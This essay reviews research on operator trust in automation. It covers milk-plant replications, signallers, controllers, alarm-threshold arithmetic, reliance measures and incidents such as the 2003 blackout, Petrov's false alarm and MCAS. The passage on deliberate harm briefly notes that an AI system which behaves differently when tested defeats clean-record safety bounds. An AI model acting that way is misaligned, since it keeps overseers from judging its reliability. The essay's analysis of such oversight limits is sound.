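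*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared automation with human partners in equivalent process-control tasks. Trust was related to the division of work in the same way in both cases, but less strongly with a human partner. Operators with a human partner were also influenced by how trustworthy they thought they appeared to that partner, but this did not affect their use of automation.

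### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Muir and Moray's most widely cited result concerns how trust develops. Muir had adapted three ideas from a theory of trust between people. Predictability is how consistently the machine behaves in a given situation. Dependability is how far the operator can count on the machine as a whole. Faith is the operator's expectation that the machine will handle situations for which the operator has no evidence yet.

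Muir expected operators to base their trust first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith as they gained experience. In the experiments, the order was reversed, and faith was the best predictor of trust at the start. If operators do begin with faith, what they hear about a system before using it may matter a great deal, though the system's early performance probably matters more if they begin with dependability.

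Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students, who trained for at least eight sessions before running the nine plants. Three students let the plant crash, so she analysed only the other nine students' results. Dependability best predicted their trust at every stage she examined. After they first used the automatic pump, their ratings of dependability accounted for 90% of the variation in trust, compared with 45% for faith. By the end of training, the figures were 86% and 26%. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the version Lee and others published in 2021 as a failed replication.

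Nine people are too few to rank such closely related ratings with much confidence. The usual 95% range around those first figures is roughly 59% to 98% for dependability and nearly 0% to 85% for faith. The wording of the questions also favoured dependability. For dependability, the students rated how far they could count on the pump to do its job, and for overall trust, how far they trusted it. Most people would give similar answers to both. But Lee had translated these questions from the original experiment, so their wording does not readily explain why the results changed.

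*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two more experiments, the second with engineering students because the original study had used them. In both, dependability best predicted trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. Three experiments now contradict the claim that trust begins with faith, although Jieun Lee worked on all of them and an independent team might still find something different.

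Her thesis suggests that faith could matter more when people understand how all the parts of the plant work. In a later study with engineering students, faith best predicted trust under that condition. This makes sense, since someone who knows why a pump behaves as it does has some basis for predicting how it will handle a new situation.

The importance of competence is also less certain than it seemed in 1996. In Jieun Lee's first study, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did. The questionnaire defined responsibility as how far the pump performed the task it was designed for and maintained the volume of milk in the system, and competence as how far it worked properly and produced the requested flow. These qualities are similar, and students who rated the pump highly on one usually rated it highly on the other (the correlation was 0.79), so the change in order may mean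 little.

Faults still reduced trust, but less consistently. An erratic display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100, while errors in the pump's control had no significant effect overall. Nine of the 12 students noticed that something was wrong but could not say how the pump errors differed from the display errors. Lee's plant used a standard flow of 20 litres a second, whereas a picture of the original shows 80. A 10% error would have been 2 litres a second in her plant and 8 in the original, so her students may have found the faults harder to notice. Their separate ratings of the pump's control and display also showed no significant differences, so they are of little use in judging whether distrust spreads from one to the other.

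People who trusted the pump more tended to use it more, but the correlation was only 0.31, so differences in trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in use. Three students ran the pump only by hand and three ran it only automatically, so any changes in their trust during the experiment did not change which mode they used.

Lee's students left the pump on automatic 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original experiment. She suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s. Alternatively, her students may have found manual control difficult in their first practice session and lost confidence in their own ability, which would fit John Lee's findings. The replications support a general link between trust and use, but not the view that operators use a control only as far as they trust it.

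### Signallers who doubted the software and left it on

Balfe and colleagues tested these ideas on professionals. They observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four British signalling centres. All the signallers were men with at least five years' experience of using ARS. The researchers happened to observe three of them twice, which made 24 observations of 90 minutes each. Every five seconds, a researcher recorded what the signaller was doing. Each signaller also rated his agreement with 19 statements about the software.

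On average, the signallers spent 48% of their time monitoring the trains, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. They spent most of the rest on planning and communication. Individuals behaved very differently, even at the same workstation with nearly identical traffic. Across all observations, the share of time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%.

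The signallers' overall trust in ARS was neutral, and three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. All agreed that it performed well in normal running, but they rated it poorly in disruption. Most also considered it less competent than themselves. Yet all but one left ARS running. If people used automation only when they trusted it more than their own abilities, most of these men would have set the routes by hand.

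The students in the milk plant could only run the pump themselves or hand it over completely, whereas a signaller can leave ARS on and overrule individual decisions. Software that routes punctual trains correctly saves him work even if his own judgement is better. His trust may therefore affect how often he intervenes more than whether he uses the system.

To test this, the researchers compared the signallers who intervened least at each workstation (eight in total) with those who intervened most (five in total). Those who intervened most reported less trust in ARS. They were less likely to say that they understood how it worked or why it made its decisions, and more likely to call it unpredictable. The groups differed on only one of the six statements about reliability and competence.

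Thirteen people is a small sample for comparing groups on 19 statements. Even if the groups did not really differ, about one statement would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level by chance. Seven statements showed one, which is hard to dismiss. But people tend to answer similar statements in similar ways, so these are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

Reliability probably mattered less in this study because the signallers all worked with a mature system that rarely broke down. They largely agreed about its reliability, so their opinions of it could not explain why some intervened far more than others. Reliability would presumably matter again if ARS started to fail every week, so the result does not mean that designers can neglect it.

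Signallers' understanding of ARS varied more, and they need that understanding to anticipate what it will do. A signaller who knows how the software ranks late trains can often predict its choice and leave it alone. Without that knowledge, the signaller must either intervene early in case the software chooses badly or wait and risk a delay.

The signallers' answers are hard to interpret, however. Those who intervened least were also more inclined to agree that ARS gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it does not. Some may have liked the software and agreed with anything good about it. The researchers did not test the signallers' knowledge, so agreement with "I understand how ARS works" may partly reflect the same general approval. Intervening less may also improve signallers' understanding of ARS, because they see more of what it does when left alone.

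The number of interventions is not a stable measure of one person's trust either. One signaller intervened much more on one day than on another at the same workstation, although trains ran smoothly on both days. The researchers could not explain the difference.

The signallers' monitoring did not follow the laboratory pattern. Those who monitored ARS most did not report significantly less trust than those who monitored it least. None of the men left his workstation for as long as three minutes. They seem to have regarded monitoring as part of the job, however much they trusted the software.

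### Air traffic controllers who check their tools

Air traffic controllers also work with tools they only partly trust. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and held discussions with 12 of them and with instructors at a training college. The controllers' tools include software that predicts when aircraft may come too close together. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged were never conflicts, and that controllers had to become good at identifying the real ones. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time but had learned to be careful in particular situations after being "caught out here before".

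Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge of where a tool is strong or weak as knowing its "trust contours". It resembles the well-calibrated trust discussed earlier. Controllers develop it partly through their own experience and partly by sharing tips with their watch, the team they regularly work shifts with. Different watches use the same tools in somewhat different ways.

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), a further report on this research, explains what controllers do when they doubt a tool. They recognise unusual cases in which they or their colleagues have found it unreliable, and use their understanding of how it works to judge whether it might be wrong. They also compare its output with that of other tools. They are trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision.

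Comparing tools helps most when they use different data. The conflict-detection function in upper airspace, for example, bases its predictions on the clearances that controllers have issued to aircraft. If an aircraft does not follow its clearance, the prediction may be wrong, but the radar display should still show where the aircraft is.

Controllers could not manage current traffic without automated tools, so they may have to use a tool they distrust. They are also supposed to check the tools they trust completely. Trust can affect how carefully they check, but traffic levels and training limit their choice about whether to rely on the tools.

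These interviews and observations cannot show how accurately controllers judge their tools. A controller who says she can recognise a false alert may occasionally dismiss a real one, and Procter and Rouncefield did not measure how often this happens. They point out that air traffic control remains safe despite its imperfect tools. The controllers' skill is a likely reason, but safety also depends on their colleagues, their procedures and the warning systems.

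### What students can show about professionals

The milk plant experiments have an advantage over the field studies because the researchers chose the faults and could observe how each one affected people's trust. In their field study, for example, Balfe and colleagues could not give some signallers a better understanding of ARS and see whether they intervened less. Experiments with students are therefore useful for testing whether a fault or a misleading display can change trust.

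Experiments with students are much less useful for estimating how large the effect would be in a control room. Students come to know a simulated pump over a few dozen runs, while the signallers had used ARS for at least five years. Jieun Lee notes that her participants knew that nobody could get hurt and that they would receive no bonus or penalty for their performance. Professionals also have formal training and colleagues who can warn them about a system's weaknesses. Much of what a student knows about a pump may come from a single failure, whereas a signaller can compare a failure with thousands of earlier decisions.

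Student experiments may be more relevant when professionals receive a system that nobody has used before. Procter and Rouncefield did their research for Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents for air traffic control. An agent might recommend actions to a controller or control a section of airspace under her supervision. At first, controllers would know little about when the agent performs poorly, much like students using the pump for the first time.

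But she would start with far more confidence in her ability to do the job by hand. If the findings on self-confidence apply to her, she would use the agent less than a student who trusted it equally. That could change if supervision replaced much of her practice. Controllers in the UK must complete at least 14 hours of controlling a month to remain qualified, and Procter and Rouncefield cite warnings that a purely supervisory role could erode their skills. If she became less confident as a result, she might rely on the agent more without trusting it more.

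## How much should an operator rely on an imperfect system?

Signallers leave Automatic Route Setting (ARS) running partly because it saves them work, and air traffic controllers use their conflict tools partly because they could not manage the traffic without them. Neither fact shows whether they rely on these systems too much or too little. The right amount depends on how often the system is correct, how serious each kind of mistake is and how likely the system is to do harm on purpose. Fairly simple arithmetic can combine these factors. All the figures in the worked examples are invented.

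### How likely is an alarm to be true?

Suppose a dangerous event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 periods of operation, and an alarm detects 99% of these events but also sounds in 1% of safe periods. In 100,000 periods, 100 will be dangerous, and the alarm will sound in 99 of them. It will also sound in 999 of the 99,900 safe periods. The operator therefore hears 1,098 alarms, of which 99, or about 9%, are true.

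Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. If b is the share of periods that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous events the alarm catches and f the share of safe periods in which it sounds, then:

P(danger, given an alarm) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)) = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.09

Most people find counting cases easier than using the formula. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians diagnostic problems of this type. The physicians correctly solved 10% of the problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as counts.

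An alarm from this system is informative even though 91% of its alarms are false, because it raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 9%. Making the detector sensitive enough to catch every dangerous event would hardly help, since only 9.1% of alarms would then be true. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of safe periods would raise the share of true alarms to about 50%. This has a larger effect because danger is rare, so nearly all the opportunities for error occur in safe periods.

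Real warning systems can have similar figures. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) examined a US program called Conflict Probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead for aircraft that may come too close together. Engineers had tested it on recorded traffic from Washington and Chicago, shifting flight times to create conflicts. Only 10 to 12% of its alerts were true before the adjustments they were testing, rising to 20 to 25% with the best ones. Yet with those best adjustments, it gave a false alert in only about 4 to 5% of encounters without a conflict.

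### Responding to alarms and to silence

In the example, the alarm stays silent in 98,902 periods and misses a dangerous event in one of them. The operator can therefore be almost certain that a silent period is safe, even though she should be doubtful when an alarm sounds.

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which is not acting when no warning sounds. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it. If an operator rates her trust in an alarm at 60 out of 100, that single rating does not show whether she doubts its warnings, its silence or both.

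The distinction between misses and false alarms matters to designers because they can usually trade one for the other. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer events but gives more false alarms. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), people flew simulated drones with aids that were right 60% of the time. An aid that tended to miss problems made them look less at a separate surveillance task, presumably because they were watching for problems themselves. When an aid that tended to give false alarms sounded, they were slower to check the system it was monitoring.

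The two responses are partly linked, however. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley that Schuler summarises, missed events affected only reliance on silence, but false alarms affected both this reliance and compliance. A false alarm is hard to overlook, and people may take it as evidence about the whole device.

People may also react more strongly to misses than to false alarms, though this can depend on how reliability is measured. Schuler cites work by Gérard and Manzey in which participants acted on alarms without checking about 25% less when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their reliance on silence fell by as much when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%. The error rate rose threefold for alarms, from 10% to 30%, and three and a half times for silences, from 2% to 7%, so the two reactions were roughly in proportion to the increase in errors.

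### When should an operator act?

An operator who knows that an alarm has a 9% chance of being true still has to consider costs before deciding what to do. Let p be the probability of danger, C_f the cost of a needless action, and C_m the additional cost of missing a dangerous event rather than responding to it in time.

If she acts, she wastes C_f whenever there was no danger, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. If she does nothing, it is p × C_m. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. She should therefore act when p × C_m is greater than (1 − p) × C_f, which rearranges to:

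p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Doctors have a version of the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* explains that Pauker and Kassirer looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient have equal expected value. Above that probability, the doctor should treat.

If a needless action causes a loss of 10 units and a missed event causes a loss of 1,000, the operator should act when the chance that an alarm is true is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. She should therefore act on alarms that have a 9% chance of being true, although 91% of them are false. Over the 1,098 alarms, acting on every one would lose 9,990 units through needless actions, while ignoring every one would lose 99,000.

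If a needless action costs 100 and a missed event 500, the threshold for acting rises to about 17%. The alarm alone no longer justifies acting, but ignoring it would still cost 45 on average (9% of 500). A sensible operator would check whether the danger is real, provided checking costs less than 45. The table assumes that a check is always right and costs 20.

| Average cost per alarm | Needless action 10, missed event 1,000 | Needless action 100, missed event 500 |
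|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | 9 | 91 |
| Ignore | 90 | 45 |
| Check first | 20 | 20 |

Checking wastes money when it costs more than acting. In the first case, the operator would spend 20 on a check to avoid a needless action that costs 10. If the check cost less than 9, checking would be better than obeying in that case too.

Schuler gives a general rule for when to check, which he credits to Yang. A check that costs k is worthwhile when the probability of danger, p, is between k/C_m and 1 − k/C_f. In the second case, the range is 4% to 80%. Below it, danger is too unlikely to justify a check, and above it the operator should act immediately.

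This assumes that the check is perfect and fast. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the equivalent rule for an imperfect medical test, with a lower threshold for testing and an upper one for treating without a test. A less accurate test is less useful, so the range between the thresholds is narrower. Delay has a similar effect. If one real event in ten did its damage while the operator was still checking, the average cost of checking in the second case would rise from 20 to about 24.5. Checking would still be the best option, but not if it took so long that most real events did their damage first.

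The same arithmetic applies when the system is silent. The chance of danger is then only 1 in 98,902, so if a missed event costs 500 units, a check is worth at most about 0.005 units. If a missed event cost 10 million units, a check that cost up to 100 units would be worth making every time. This may be why air traffic controllers must check even the tools they trust completely.

These calculations treat each alarm separately, so they leave out how repeated false alarms affect people's response to the next one. They also require somebody to judge how bad events such as a blackout or a collision would be. The operator is rarely the right person to do that during an alarm, so it makes sense for her organisation to work out the thresholds in advance and write them into procedures.

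### Is there a minimum useful reliability?

Many designers cite 70% as the accuracy an aid must reach. The figure comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), in which Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. Schuler says the comparisons came from 20 studies, while Rein and colleagues count 16.

Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly harmed it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few aids that did even better or worse scored 2 or −2. They fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all its judgements that were correct. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to help.

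Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise because they wanted a standard for Conflict Probe. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not just whether it was significant. Their line crossed zero at 65%, which seems to confirm the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from one research group and used very similar tasks.

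Most of the participants were not experts in the task, and only one of the 12 studies concerned air traffic control. An aid can easily help a beginner who performs badly without it. Rein and colleagues point out that experienced controllers already perform at a high level, so even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might worsen their performance. The 70% figure could also be too high for some purposes, because Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see the raw information themselves. A less reliable aid might be valuable to an operator who has no other source.

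A more basic problem is that reliability depends on how one counts quiet periods. The alarm in the first example is right in 99% of periods because it correctly stays silent in almost all of them. A device that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of periods but useless. Without the correct silences, the first alarm's reliability falls to 9%. Rein and colleagues found the same difficulty with Conflict Probe. In the Washington data, its best reliability was 96% if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored and 19% if they counted none. Many of those pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them. The choice of which pairs to count therefore determined whether the program was far above or far below the 70% line.

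The figure also does not account for the consequences of responding to an alarm or missing a real event. An alarm that is true 9% of the time is worth obeying when the response causes little disruption and a missed event would cause serious harm, but one that is true 90% of the time may not be worth obeying if the response is to black out a city.

In theory, an aid that an operator can ignore without penalty should never make her worse off, however unreliable it is. Any harm must come from the attention it takes up or from people following it when they should not. There is evidence that people do follow aids they should ignore. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment, and they found them especially hard to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging. Wickens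 and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, also note that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it.

Schuler is more optimistic about people's judgement. He combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, and found that as the share of true alarms rose, people checked alarms less often and more often followed them without checking. The two trends crossed at about 70% true alarms. He takes the resemblance to Wickens and Dixon's figure as a sign that people check when they should. But his figure is the share of alarms that are true, and theirs is the share of all the system's judgements that are correct, so the match may be a coincidence. Only three of his studies measured how often people checked alarms. The right point to stop checking also depends on how burdensome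 a check is, as the table above shows.

### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice usually judge reliance case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A person relies appropriately if she can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly.

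In a typical experiment, the participant makes a decision, sees the system's advice and then makes a final decision. The informative cases are those in which her first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible results:

| | She changes her decision | She keeps her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Correct reliance on the AI | Incorrect self-reliance |
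| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often a person accepts correct advice that she initially disagreed with. Relative self-reliance is how often she rejects wrong advice when her first answer was right.

Imagine two grid operators who each initially disagree with an advisory tool 100 times. The tool is right in 60 of these cases and the operator in the other 40. Both operators accept 45 of the 60 correct recommendations, so both score 75% for relative AI reliance. The first rejects 10 of the 40 wrong recommendations and scores 25% for relative self-reliance, while the second rejects 30 and scores 75%.

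The first operator accepts three-quarters of the tool's advice whether it is right or wrong, so she would do as well choosing at random which recommendations to follow. For a person who cannot tell good advice from bad, the two ratios always add up to about 100%. The second operator's ratios add up to 150%, so she can tell the difference fairly well.

Counting acceptances alone can mislead. The first operator accepted 75 recommendations and the second 55, which might suggest that the first made better use of the tool. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes another approach, which is to compare how well the person and the AI do together with how well the person does alone. By that test the first operator does well, since she made 55 correct decisions with the tool and would have made 40 without it. But she would have made 60 if she had accepted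 every recommendation.

All these measures are easier to use in a laboratory than in a control room, because someone has to know the right answer and the operator has to decide before seeing the advice, which seldom happens with an alarm. The measures also leave out cases in which the operator and the system make the same mistake, and they count trivial and disastrous errors equally.

These measures also score a decision by its outcome. The operator in the earlier example obeys an alarm with a 9% chance of being true because missing a real event would be a hundred times as bad as acting needlessly. If she thought all was well until the alarm sounded, the measures would count 999 of her 1,098 responses as over-reliance, even though obeying was right each time on the information she had. A fairer test would be whether she acted when the probability was above the threshold and held back when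 it was below.

### Adding the possibility of deliberate harm

The discussion so far has assumed that the system's errors are all accidental. Suppose an organisation is deciding whether a person or a machine should perform a routine action. The person errs once in 100 actions and each error causes a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 0.1 per action. The machine errs once in 10,000 actions with the same loss per error, so its expected loss from accidental errors is 0.001 per action, 100 times lower than the person's.

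Now suppose that each action also carries a probability q that the machine does deliberate damage, with a loss of 1,000,000, perhaps because an intruder has altered it. Its expected loss becomes 0.001 + 1,000,000q. The machine is better only if this is less than 0.1, so q must be below 0.000000099, or about 1 in 10 million.

Making the machine more accurate barely changes this limit. Even if it never made an accidental error, q would still have to be below 1 in 10 million. Even a slight suspicion can reverse the choice. If q were 1 in a million, the machine's expected loss would be about ten times the person's, even though its daily performance would look just as good as before.

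An organisation can use the length of a clean record to judge whether q, the chance of damage for each action, is low enough. After n actions without damage, it can be 95% confident that q is no more than about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no damage in n actions is (1 − q)^n, and setting that equal to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons whose new technique has not yet harmed anyone.

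To bring 3/n down to 1 in 10 million, the machine would need about 30 million error-free actions. At one action a minute, day and night, that would take more than 57 years. A hundred copies could complete that many in about seven months, but an intruder who found a way into one might be able to alter them all.

Some statisticians would object to using the rule of three here. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a 95% bound chosen out of caution may backfire when used in a decision, and they recommend using all the available information. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that comparisons based on the rule can mix methods and become incoherent. The calculation above has this fault because it compares a pessimistic figure for the machine with an average figure for the person. Someone who used the average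 for both and initially treated every value of q as equally likely would need about 10 million clean actions.

Prior information can change the answer far more than that. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 machines of this type contains sabotage, which strikes at random about once in 1,000 actions. A new machine's average q is then 1 in a million, which is too high. But a sabotaged machine has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 actions without the sabotage striking, so a clean record of that length would practically rule out sabotage.

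If the sabotage waits for a particular date, as with the altered relay described earlier, the same record provides no evidence against it, and after 30 million clean actions the chance that the machine contains sabotage would still be 1 in 1,000. *Statistics for Business* notes that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. Wear and random faults may come close to meeting that condition, but an intruder who chooses when to act does not, nor does an AI system that behaves differently when tested. A clean record supports the bound only if the machine would behave the same way in conditions where people have not observed it.

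A critic can also misuse the calculation to reject any machine by imagining a large enough disaster. One safeguard is to apply the same test to the person who would otherwise do the job, since people commit sabotage too. If that person would do the same damage with a probability of 1 in a million per action, the machine is better as long as q is below about 1.1 in a million, which is 11 times the previous limit.

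An organisation can also reduce the damage the machine can do. If a separate safeguard limited the loss to 10,000, the machine would be the better choice whenever q was below about 1 in 100,000, and some 300,000 clean actions would be enough to support that bound. The railway interlocking is such a safeguard for ARS, because it blocks unsafe routes regardless of why they were requested. It protects against an intruder who controls the route-setting software only if that intruder cannot also alter the interlocking.

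## When is suspicion of a control system justified?

Even a one-in-a-million chance of sabotage can outweigh a machine's advantage in accuracy. Operators can't measure that chance directly, so they have to estimate it from odd readings, phone calls, news about the vendor and what they know of the system's history, usually before anyone knows whether the system has been sabotaged.

Distrust is warranted if the evidence available at the time supports it, whatever happens later. An operator who shuts down a system on strong evidence of tampering has judged well, even if the system turns out to be sound. This standard is hard to apply after an accident, because the people who write accounts of it already know which clues mattered. Signs that a system is broken justify distrust, but suspicion also requires some reason to think that somebody means harm.

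### An alarm that failed without warning

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004). In *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed events in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. FirstEnergy's computers collected grid readings and sounded an alarm when a line disconnected or a measurement went outside its limits. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled while processing a single event, and no more alarms came. FirstEnergy had not set up a warning for a failure of the alarm system itself.

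The rest of the system went on collecting valid data. The operators could have learned the state of the grid by checking their displays one by one, but they did not know they needed to. They took the alarm's silence to mean that nothing had changed. Such silence is normally very good evidence of safety, but only while the alarm is working.

At 14:41 the main server failed. A backup took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later. The computers automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. The alarms were still frozen, but diagnostics showed every process running, so the IT staff believed they had fixed the problem. They had not told the operators about the failure and did not ask them whether the alarms had come back. The IT staff learned that the alarms were dead only at 15:42, when an operator told them. By then three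 major transmission lines, none loaded above its rating, had touched overgrown trees and disconnected.

The operators had received several clues. At 14:32 American Electric Power, a neighbouring company, called about a shared line that had disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm for this, and its operator dismissed the report as either wrong or irrelevant to his system. Later, staff at a nuclear plant called because they thought nearby lines had tripped, and MISO, the Midwest grid coordinator, called about a possible overload. Displays that normally refreshed every one to three seconds may have taken as long as 59 seconds. The pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines because they were repeating the last valid reading, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed.

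A calculation with invented numbers can help judge whether the operator was wrong to dismiss AEP's call. Suppose that the alarm system is down for 1 of every 1,000 hours, and that callers report events with no matching alarm 50 times as often when it is down as when it works. One such call raises the chance that the system is down from 0.1% to about 5%. A second call from somebody with separate instruments raises it to 71%, and a third to 99%. Repeated calls from AEP about the same line would raise it less, but the calls from AEP, the nuclear plant and MISO were closer to being independent.

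On these figures, the operator could reasonably have believed after one call that his alarms were probably working. He still should have checked, because a 5% chance of running a grid without alarms easily justified a call to the IT staff, who had already received a page about failed remote terminals. He also had reason to start with a higher estimate than 1 in 1,000, since the alarm software had failed before and FirstEnergy had decided to replace the whole system.

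A technician at FirstEnergy noticed that the computers were having problems. In call transcripts published by the Sun Journal (2003), a regional engineer asked why the company had not responded to a line outage, and the technician replied, "We have no clue. Our computer is giving us fits, too."

There was therefore good reason to distrust the alarms well before the blackout, but not to suspect an attacker. The investigators had a team look for a cyberattack, and The Register reports that the computer failure had nothing to do with one. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided, did and failed to do, rather than to the alarm processor.

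### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet bunker south of Moscow that was responsible for validating warnings from satellites watching American missile fields. The system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and no missiles arrived.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the false alarm may have occurred because high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors, which were looking for the hot gases of a missile. The sun, the base and the satellite could line up this way near the equinox. Petrov knew none of this, so it does not help justify his decision.

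Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm, gave several reasons over the years. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the main one was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage of missiles, not just five. He also doubted the satellites, which the Soviet Union had brought into its command system only that year, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual.

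The clear radar screens are weaker evidence for Petrov's judgment than they look. Forden and colleagues explain that the radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave perhaps 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites might give 30. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* puts his decision less than five minutes after the alert began, when the screens would have been clear whether or not missiles were on their way. The radar could support his view only later that night.

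Petrov's argument about the number of missiles is better, though it depended on his understanding of American strategy. A small first strike against Soviet leaders was conceivable, and NATO was preparing a nuclear exercise that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for an invasion. But for his conclusion to hold, a small strike only had to be less likely than an error in a new warning system. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any night was 1 in 100,000, that one attack in ten would begin with about five missiles, and that the satellites would falsely report such an attack once in 1,000 nights. False reports would outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1. These figures are invented, but Petrov's conclusion would hold even if they changed greatly. If attacks were 100 times as likely, a report of five missiles would still be false about ten times out of 11.

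Petrov was far less confident. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* reports him saying that the odds had been 50-50 and that he was never absolutely sure. WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) says that he always put the decision down more to gut feeling than to logic, and quotes him as telling himself that he would not cause a third world war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he denied having had time for such thoughts and said that he had to judge how reliable the computer's information was. He was recalling five minutes of shock decades later, so he may not have known exactly why he decided as he did.

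Even at 50-50 odds, Petrov had good reason not to confirm the attack. Confirming a false alarm might have led Soviet leaders to launch a nuclear strike. If he had dismissed a real attack, they would have lost the extra warning from the satellites, but the radars would still have given them several minutes. His decision to report a malfunction as a fact is harder to defend. If he really thought the odds were even, the accurate report was that he could not confirm a launch, though his superiors might not have reacted as calmly to that.

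Petrov's reasons were sound on the whole, and better than "a gut feeling" suggests. Part of the luck was that he was on duty. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders, and that any of them would have raised the alarm. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not interfere with both views at once. Later officers therefore did not have to rely so heavily on a guess about American strategy.

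### When somebody hides what a machine can do

FirstEnergy's operators and Petrov faced equipment that had failed, but nobody had hidden a function from them or faked a reading. The Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, is the best-known case of a control function that its users had not heard of. An airliner is not infrastructure in the sense used here, but pilots supervise automation much as grid operators do.

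The function, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In the original design, it relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not explain it in the pilots' flight manual. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight. The crew eventually cut electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving and landed safely. The next day, another crew in the same aircraft did not find that solution, and all 189 people on board died.

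Both crews had good reason to distrust the controls, because something kept pushing the nose down against their commands. But they had no evidence of a hidden function, and a pilot who suspected one beforehand would have been guessing. The people who could have judged the danger worked at Boeing and the regulator. A 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described Boeing's strong commercial motive for playing down the function, which was to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if such training became necessary. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS.

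Boeing's concealment of the function worked against pilots, even though nobody at the company wanted an aircraft to crash. That is enough to justify suspicion in Calhoun and colleagues' sense. After Boeing disclosed the function in November 2018, pilots had grounds to ask what else the company had left out. But disclosure did not make them safe. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew also cut the power to the tail but could not move it by hand at high speed, and 157 people died.

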